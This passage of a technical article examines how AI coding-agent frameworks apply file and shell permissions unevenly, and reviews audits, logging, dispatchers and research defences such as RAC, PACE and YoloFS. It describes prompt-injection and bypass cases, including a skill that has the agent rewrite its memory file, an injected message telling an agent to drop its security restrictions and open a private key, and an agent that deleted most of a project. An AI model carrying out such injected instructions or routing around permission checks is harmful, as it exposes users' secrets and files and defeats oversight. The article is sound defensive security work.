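Most of the 615 were about the privileges of extensions. OpenClaw's trust model, which states whom and what the framework trusts, treats plug-ins like other local code, so a plug-in with the user's full access is working as intended. The same finding would be a defect in a framework that promised to confine plug-ins.

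People can also disagree about a finding even when the trust model is clear. The scan found a skill that told the agent to change `MEMORY.md`, which influences later sessions. Nian and colleagues point out that a malicious skill could use such a change to affect the agent's behaviour long after the original task. OpenClaw's policy treats the file as trusted because anyone who can edit it already has the operator's access. That is reasonable when a person edits the file, but less convincing when the agent edits it on a skill's instructions. Still, without a written trust model, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the maintainers had overlooked the risk or accepted it.

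### Auditing the configuration

Users can do a smaller version of the comparison on their own settings. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* describes a command, `openclaw security audit`, that looks for risky combinations. For example, it warns if the user has turned off the write and edit tools but left the shell available without a sandbox that limits its file access. It also warns if plug-in tools may be reachable under a permissive policy, or if the user has configured a sandbox but left it off.

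A user can suppress a warning and record a reason, such as trust in a particular plug-in. The suppressed finding stays in the machine-readable report, and users can't turn off the notice that results have been filtered. The command's `--fix` option tightens file permissions and some messaging settings, but it doesn't disable tools, so the user has to deal with the unconfined shell separately.

Apache Magpie has a similar program that checks an agent's allow list. It returns an error code if the list contains a forbidden entry, so an automated job can stop before the agent starts.

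These audits rely on the framework applying its settings. A Kimi Code CLI user's deny rules could all have passed such an audit even though the framework never loaded them.

### Checking whether the gate ran

Logs can reveal a missing check if they contain the right fields. If every shell command needs approval but the log records only the commands, an auditor can't tell whether the framework followed the rule. Nian and colleagues allow three results for such an audit: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that the third result is unavoidable if every relevant record lacks a field the rule depends on, so logging more commands in the same format wouldn't help.

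For workspace confinement, a useful record would include the tool, the canonical path, the execution mode, the rule that matched, and the decision. It should also include refusals and retries, because otherwise an auditor might see an approved email without learning that the framework had blocked an earlier version.

A call that never reaches the gate leaves no entry in the gate's log, so the framework also needs to record the same call number at the point where it opens a file or starts a process. Any operation without a matching gate decision has bypassed the gate. Wang and colleagues used similar evidence to identify the enforcement failures in their replay.

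Such records need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call and signs a record of it so that later changes can be detected. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model's reply usually takes a second or more. Two of the group also developed Aegis, so the figure isn't independent.

*ClawKeeper* (2026) describes an after-the-fact scan of 228 OpenClaw events, including records made before tool calls. The scan found a message that told the agent to forget its security restrictions and open a private key file. Searching for suspicious text helps detect attacks, but an auditor looking for missing checks should also include ordinary calls, because a harmless edit with no gate decision reveals the same gap as a malicious one.

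### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers found many of OpenClaw's published defects, including the patch defect and the mismatch in command approval. Some now use language models to search code. GitHub's Security Lab says many of the serious defects it finds this way are authorisation bypasses or leaks of private data. Its researchers still verify the results by hand before reporting them.

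A good report identifies the version and configuration, the rule that should have applied, the missing check and its effect, and uses a harmless marker file as evidence. OpenClaw also asks reporters to explain why the problem is within its trust model, and may close reports without this explanation.

The patch defect shows how private disclosure can work. Endor Labs' analyser flagged it on 3 February. Kennedy confirmed it the next day and reported it on 5 February. OpenClaw released the fix on 14 February, and the advisory followed five days later, so users could already update when the details became public.

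Kennedy wrote in a post on 19 February that people who used the sandbox were already protected. They were protected from the reported defect, but the sandboxed branch still had a separate gap for other mounted folders. A maintainer who receives a report about one branch should therefore also compare every protection on the other branch, including settings that the fix introduces.

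## How are the gaps closed, and do they stay closed?

A developer can add a missing check in the tool itself, in a function that several tools share, in a dispatcher that receives every tool call, or in the operating system. A check further from the tool catches more mistakes in tool code, but it has less information about what the tool is doing.

The table compares the four remedies against the causes of inconsistent protection. The last column applies only if the whole framework runs inside the operating system's limits, which most products don't do by default.

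| Cause of the gap | Check in one tool | Shared function that opens files | One dispatcher | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing tool lacks the check | Closed for that tool | Closed for tools that use the function | Closed if the tool's declaration is correct | Closed |
| Someone adds a tool later | Open | Open if the tool opens files itself | The framework refuses the tool until someone declares it | Closed |
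| Two modes run different code | Open unless both get the check | Closed if both use the function | Closed if both use the dispatcher | Closed |
| The framework opens a file without a tool call | Open | Closed if that code uses the function | Open | Closed |
| A command starts a program that opens files | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| The rules don't cover the action | Open | Open | Open | Open |

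### Adding the check to one tool

Suppose a framework's image tool opens any path that the model supplies.

```python
# Before
def load_image(path):
    return open_file(path)

# After
def load_image(path):
    safe_path = check_inside(path, workspace)
    return open_file(safe_path)
```

Here `check_inside` stands for a complete path guard. It returns the canonical path or raises an error, and the tool opens the returned path instead of the model's original text.

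A developer can write, review and release such a small change within days, so it is usually the right first response to a reported defect. OpenClaw released its fix for the patch tool nine days after Kennedy reported the missing check. But the change affects only `load_image`. When OpenClaw fixed its image loader, for example, the separate image tool remained unchecked until a later release.

### Moving the check into a shared function

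In the next example, the read tool checks the path and the image tool doesn't. The repair is to make both tools use one function that checks the path and opens the file.

```python
# Before
def read_file(path):
    safe_path = check_inside(path, workspace)
    return open_file(safe_path)

def load_image(path):
    return open_file(path)

# After
def open_in_workspace(path):
    if workspace is None:
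        raise WorkspaceNotSet()
    safe_path = check_inside(path, workspace)
    return open_file(safe_path)

def read_file(path):
    return open_in_workspace(path)

def load_image(path):
    return open_in_workspace(path)
```

Developers had to remember to call OpenClaw's shared checking function, but `open_in_workspace` runs the check itself whenever it opens a file. A patch tool can call a similar function for each path it extracts from the patch. Writing, deleting and renaming need equivalent functions.

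A new tool can still bypass the function by opening files with Python's ordinary commands, as five tools in mini-coding-agent did. The project's build can automatically reject tool code that contains direct file operations, which would catch most accidental cases. This check doesn't cover file operations by a separate program that a tool starts.

### Refusing when a setting is missing

The `WorkspaceNotSet` error deals with a different cause, the missing setting that turned off PraisonAI's check. With the error, the developer finds out about the missing setting the first time the tool runs.

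Some applications need unrestricted access. Their developers should have to request it with an explicit value, such as `workspace = UNRESTRICTED`, which a reviewer can search for. For the same reason, an empty list of permitted folders should permit none. The error message should name the missing setting, because someone who sees only "access denied" may turn off the whole restriction to get the program working.

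Safe defaults are harder to introduce in a product that people already use. OpenClaw users reported a bug when the write and edit tools refused paths that their settings allowed. Maintainers can reduce the disruption by warning users for one release before changing the default, or by applying the strict default only to new installations. Neither approach protects existing users immediately, so a serious defect may justify an immediate change that breaks some of their setups.

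Each repair also needs regression tests, which catch an old defect if it returns. A useful test fails on the old code and passes on the new. For the workspace setting, the tests should cover missing, empty and invalid values, as well as a permitted path that must still work. The developer can then add these cases to the suite that runs against every tool.

### Sending every call through one dispatcher

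A dispatcher receives the model's tool call, decides whether to permit it, and only then runs the tool. Agentao, the framework by Jin and colleagues, puts built-in tools and MCP tools in one registry and sends their calls through the same decision procedure. Subagents and plug-ins don't get a separate route. The procedure works in this order:

1. It refuses calls that are malformed, name an unknown tool or break a fixed safety rule.
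2. In read-only mode, it refuses every tool whose declaration doesn't mark it as read-only.
3. It applies the deny rules for the current run.
4. It applies the rules of the host application, the program that contains the agent.
5. It applies the rules of the current permission mode.
6. If no rule has matched, it asks for confirmation if the tool's declaration requires it, and otherwise runs the tool.

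The run's deny rules come before the host's rules so that a broad permission can't cancel them. Plug-in code that runs before a call can refuse it or require confirmation, but can't turn a refusal into permission. If a plug-in is missing a check, the ordinary rules therefore still apply.

The last step is the weak point because Agentao refuses undeclared tools but runs a declared tool without a prompt if its author forgot to mark it as needing confirmation. Read-only mode has the same weakness if the author wrongly marks a tool that can write as read-only. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that tool descriptions may be incomplete, out of date or manipulated. It would be safer to ask a person whenever no rule matches, as Claude Code's Manual mode does for shell commands.

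A central decision can also rely on a poor rule. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent drafts replies to customers and may send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that confidence value as an argument in its tool call. A misleading customer message could therefore lead the model to supply a high value, and the dispatcher would enforce the rule correctly without protecting anyone. The paper gives three worked examples of the design but no measurements of how well it works.

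*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision to a separate server, so that a company can apply one policy to many agents on different machines. A small client program between each agent framework and its tools sends the details of a tool call to the server, which can permit the call, refuse it or refer it to a person. Rules can use the agent's identity, the tool's properties and arguments, the destination address and the session history. For example, an administrator could require review if an agent reads a private file and then tries to contact an outside address.

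Luo and colleagues say that connecting an existing agent to AgentGuard takes about ten lines of code, and they provide adapters for several common frameworks. The central server can judge only the calls that a client sends to it, so the policy won't apply to a tool that a developer adds outside the adapter. The client also needs to refuse calls when it can't reach the server, a case the paper doesn't discuss. Luo and colleagues compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other designs but don't report tests of its accuracy or speed.

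### Writing rules for capabilities

Even a perfect dispatcher can leave gaps if its rules name individual tools. A rule that stops the Read tool from opening `.env` doesn't cover the image tool or the search tool unless it lists them too, and every new tool that opens files has to be added. A capability rule names a kind of access, such as reading a file, and applies to every tool with that access. This use of "capability" is looser than Hardy's.

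| Tool | Read files | Write files | Start a process | Connect to a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Load image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search with a separate program | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Run command | Through the process | Through the process | Yes | Through the process |

If Ana denies all tools read access to `.env`, the rule also blocks the edit tool, which has to read a file before changing it. Claude Code's Read deny rule didn't block edits until a later release. A write tool can replace a file without reading it, so even with capability rules, the developers have to decide whether a ban on reading should also prevent replacement.

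Starting a process is the hardest capability to control, because the new process can use every other capability unless the operating system limits it. Requiring approval before a process starts would also cover the two search tools that bypassed approval in the replay by Wang and colleagues.

### Checking a call against the whole task

Two recent designs combine capability rules with information about the task. One is a session guard by Zhang and colleagues called runtime authorization consistency checking (RAC). Suppose a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times. The user's account gives the assistant access to both the calendar and email, but the task requires only the calendar. An ordinary permission check would let the assistant search the email. RAC blocks the search because the permission for this session never included email.

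The session starts with a grant that lists the permitted actions, resources and purposes. RAC translates each tool operation into a standard action label and refuses any operation that has no label. When a call uses the result of an earlier one, RAC checks the new call against the authority attached to that earlier step. Authority can narrow from step to step, but it can't grow. RAC doesn't count the model's own explanation of a call as evidence.

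RAC stopped every forbidden workflow in its main test, but that result mostly confirms that the program follows its specification, since the expected answers came from the same specification. Plans written by a language model given no information about RAC are a better test. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden actions it encountered (92.8%), compared with 68.8% for the strongest simpler method. Most misses occurred when the recorded plan didn't establish where a note or file had come from. Zhang and colleagues included only cases whose correct answer was clear from the tool calls, so real tasks are probably harder.

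RAC also ran in front of a real MCP file server, where it made every expected decision across 29 steps and stopped nine calls before they reached the server. Without RAC, five unauthorised changes to files went through. The check took a median of 0.12 milliseconds in the main test, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to leave it out.

Configuration is a bigger obstacle, because someone has to write a suitable grant for each session and label each operation correctly. The prototype also allows a call to inherit authority from only one earlier step, so it blocks a summary that combines two reports, even if the user authorised the agent to read both. A coding agent often reads several files before making one edit, so this restriction would have to be removed before RAC could be useful for programming.

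*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call just before it runs, based on the effects the call would have. It translates the call into the operation, its target and whether the effect will last, then compares these with permissions derived from the user's request. Text produced by the model can't extend those permissions. A separate check traces whether secret or untrusted data could have influenced the call. PACE refuses a call if the tool or any argument lacks a formal description.

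Li and colleagues argue that reviewing a tool or skill before installation can't replace this check. Two email skills might contain identical code but different written instructions, one telling the model to use a fixed template and the other telling it to include a password. A reviewer who checks only the code would treat them the same, but the difference shows in the message the model asks to send.

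PACE had a lower attack success rate than existing defences in 62 of 79 comparisons covering different attacks and models, and tied for the lowest in another 14. Across the full benchmarks, it reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by at most three percentage points compared with no defence. But in the worst case, one OpenAI model on one benchmark, attacks still succeeded 30.8% of the time.

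Li and colleagues also turned on the parts of PACE separately in a smaller test. The next table shows the results on two benchmarks that combine ordinary tasks with prompt injection.

| Checks turned on | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Data influence only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
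| Effects only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| All of PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The data-influence check stopped the attacks by stopping most or all of the work. Checking effects gave almost the same protection while blocking much less of the work. But even the complete system halved the number of AgentDyn tasks completed in this test. Li and colleagues note that the smaller test used a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark, so results could depend heavily on a user's own mix of tasks.

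The tested version of PACE is also more permissive than the one covered by its security proofs. It can restore a call that the data-influence check blocked if the effects check accepts it, and it can modify some calls without rechecking the result. An attacker program that adapted to PACE's responses succeeded in none of 30 cases, compared with 21 of 30 with no defence. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as high as 11%. PACE also can't detect effects missing from a tool's formal description, a common problem with shell commands.

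### Enforcing the rule on the files themselves

Operating-system limits apply to child processes that a dispatcher can't follow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the largest public catalogue of file misuse by agents, suggests how much this matters. It covers 290 public reports about 13 frameworks, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

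Zhong and colleagues attributed at least part of the problem to the framework in 218 reports (75%), to the model in 168 and to the user's approval decisions in 105. The counts overlap because one report could have several causes.

| Problem in the framework | Reports |
|---|---|
| The permission policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| A restriction on file tools did not apply to shell commands | 77 |
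| A command filter judged the text of a command and missed its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or allowed harm inside its limits | 41 |

The 77 reports in the second row describe the gap that better checks on file tools can't close. The 130 in the first row are less straightforward, because the policy itself was unsuitable, and closing every route would only have made it more consistent.

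These numbers come from what people chose to report, so popular products and dramatic losses are probably overrepresented. Some reports are about too many prompts instead of lost files. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, used an agent to label all 290, and then reviewed its work. The counts are useful for comparing kinds of failure, but they don't measure how often an agent damages files in normal use.

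Among the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% involved data or other losses the user could not fully recover. Blocking access to outside files prevents only some of this harm, because an agent must be allowed to change files inside the project and can ruin those too.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between an agent's commands and the disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original unchanged. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them. The agent can't apply its own changes or edit the access rules.

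Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS controls reads in advance. If a program tries to open a path with no rule yet, YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user, refusing access if nobody answers in time. The rule applies to any program that opens the file, so a Python script is treated the same as `cat`.

In the main safety test, Claude Code ran 11 ordinary-looking commands that also deleted or overwrote files. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it considered the changes intentional, but the changes stayed in the staging area and the original files survived. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user about the remaining one.

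The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to notice, but it would be harder to spot in a build that changes thousands of files. The test also doesn't show that a person would reject the three changes the agent accepted. One was a deployment script that copied the source code and then deleted the originals, and a hurried user could easily approve it.

YoloFS adds little delay to file operations, but it runs only on Linux and can't undo a sent message or a change to an online database. Its coverage also depends on how developers connect it. Zhong and colleagues describe an integration that reroutes the agent's commands, and they told the agents to use the shell in their test of routine tasks. A framework whose file tools run in its own process would need to send those tools' file operations through YoloFS too, or they would again be protected differently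 from shell commands.

### Strict limits and ordinary work

A common objection to strict confinement is that programmers need files outside their projects. Zhong and colleagues' test of 112 simple file tasks supports this objection. Gemini CLI, which by default refused paths outside the project, completed only 55% of the tasks that involved an external path, while the other products completed at least 97%. Users may also disable a strict rule altogether. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

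The best reply is to let users add a specific permission when a task needs it. YoloFS modestly improved Claude Code's results on 112 tasks, raising the completion rate from 98% to 99% and reducing the average number of user decisions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex completed every task with its existing sandbox, also with an average of 0.4 decisions. YoloFS's advantage over Codex is that its prompts name the file instead of displaying a long command. However, the test program accepted every request, so the experiment doesn't show whether people make better decisions when the prompt names the file.

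### What a central check can't know

Another objection is that a central check lacks information that the tools have. The edit tool can check whether the passage to be replaced occurs exactly once in a file, but a dispatcher would have to repeat much of the tool's work to do the same. The dispatcher also can't know which files a patch will change until some code has parsed the patch.

Developers can handle this by having the dispatcher apply the rules that all tools share, while each tool keeps the checks specific to its own job. A patch tool, for example, can extract the paths from a patch and give them to the dispatcher before it changes anything. It should then use the same list to make the changes, because a second interpretation of the patch could produce different paths. The code that extracts the paths is then part of the security mechanism, so it needs the same careful testing as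 the dispatcher. Anderson made the same point about programs that run with a check suspended.

### When a shared component fails

A defect in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, shows the risk of relying on one shared check. To keep login keys out of the virtual machine, a separate program on the user's computer adds them to requests for outside services. According to PCQuest, this program did not properly enforce the destinations the user had approved. A change to a third-party agent kit (a package of agent settings) could therefore send keys to an unauthorised destination without a new approval.

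The defect, CVE-2026-136998, affected 13 service integrations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub, because they all used the same code for credentials. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026 by enforcing the approved destinations. Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs, who found the defect, demonstrated it with a test key, and PCQuest's report doesn't describe any confirmed widespread misuse. Anyone who suspects that a key leaked should still replace it, because a leaked key can still be used after the update.

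This is a drawback of sharing code, but separate code has a similar drawback that is easier to overlook. OpenClaw's 13 advisories about how its messaging channels recognised senders are an example. Docker could correct all 13 integrations with one release. If each integration had handled credentials separately, some might have avoided the defect, but others could have kept it long after the first repair.

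The better way to guard against a failure in shared code is to add a second protection that doesn't depend on that code. Two checks that call the same faulty function would protect much less than two independent ones. For files, the second protection could be an operating-system sandbox around a framework that already has a path guard. For login keys, PCQuest recommends limiting what each key can do, which reduces the damage if the program that holds it makes a mistake.

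### Fixing an instance or its cause

In July 2026, Help Net Security reported that each patch to Anthropic's automated Claude Code workflow had fixed the specific weakness Elad Meged of Novee Security had reported, but that he had repeatedly found new ones afterward.

OpenClaw's file tools had a similar history on a smaller scale. Four separate repairs added nearly the same missing check, and each closed only one route.

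A fix for the cause changes what happens when the next developer forgets a declaration or path check. Developers can test for this by adding a dummy tool that has neither and trying to use it on a marker file outside the workspace. If the tool opens the file, the framework still relies on each developer to remember the checks. If the framework refuses, a forgotten check will probably produce an error instead of a security defect. The test should stay in the suite because later refactoring could remove the refusal without affecting normal use.

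Even a structural fix solves only the problem it was designed for. A shared function keeps path checks consistent across tools, but if it compares paths incorrectly, every tool's check will be wrong. Go, for example, has had to repair `os.Root` repeatedly. The five research designs are all from 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they hold up as developers add tools and change defaults.

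Users need the missing check as soon as possible, so maintainers should release a small fix without waiting for a redesign of the framework. But the public advisory reveals which check was missing, and some readers will look for the same omission in similar tools. Maintainers should therefore compare those tools before they publish the advisory, and move the check to a shared enforcement point in a later release.
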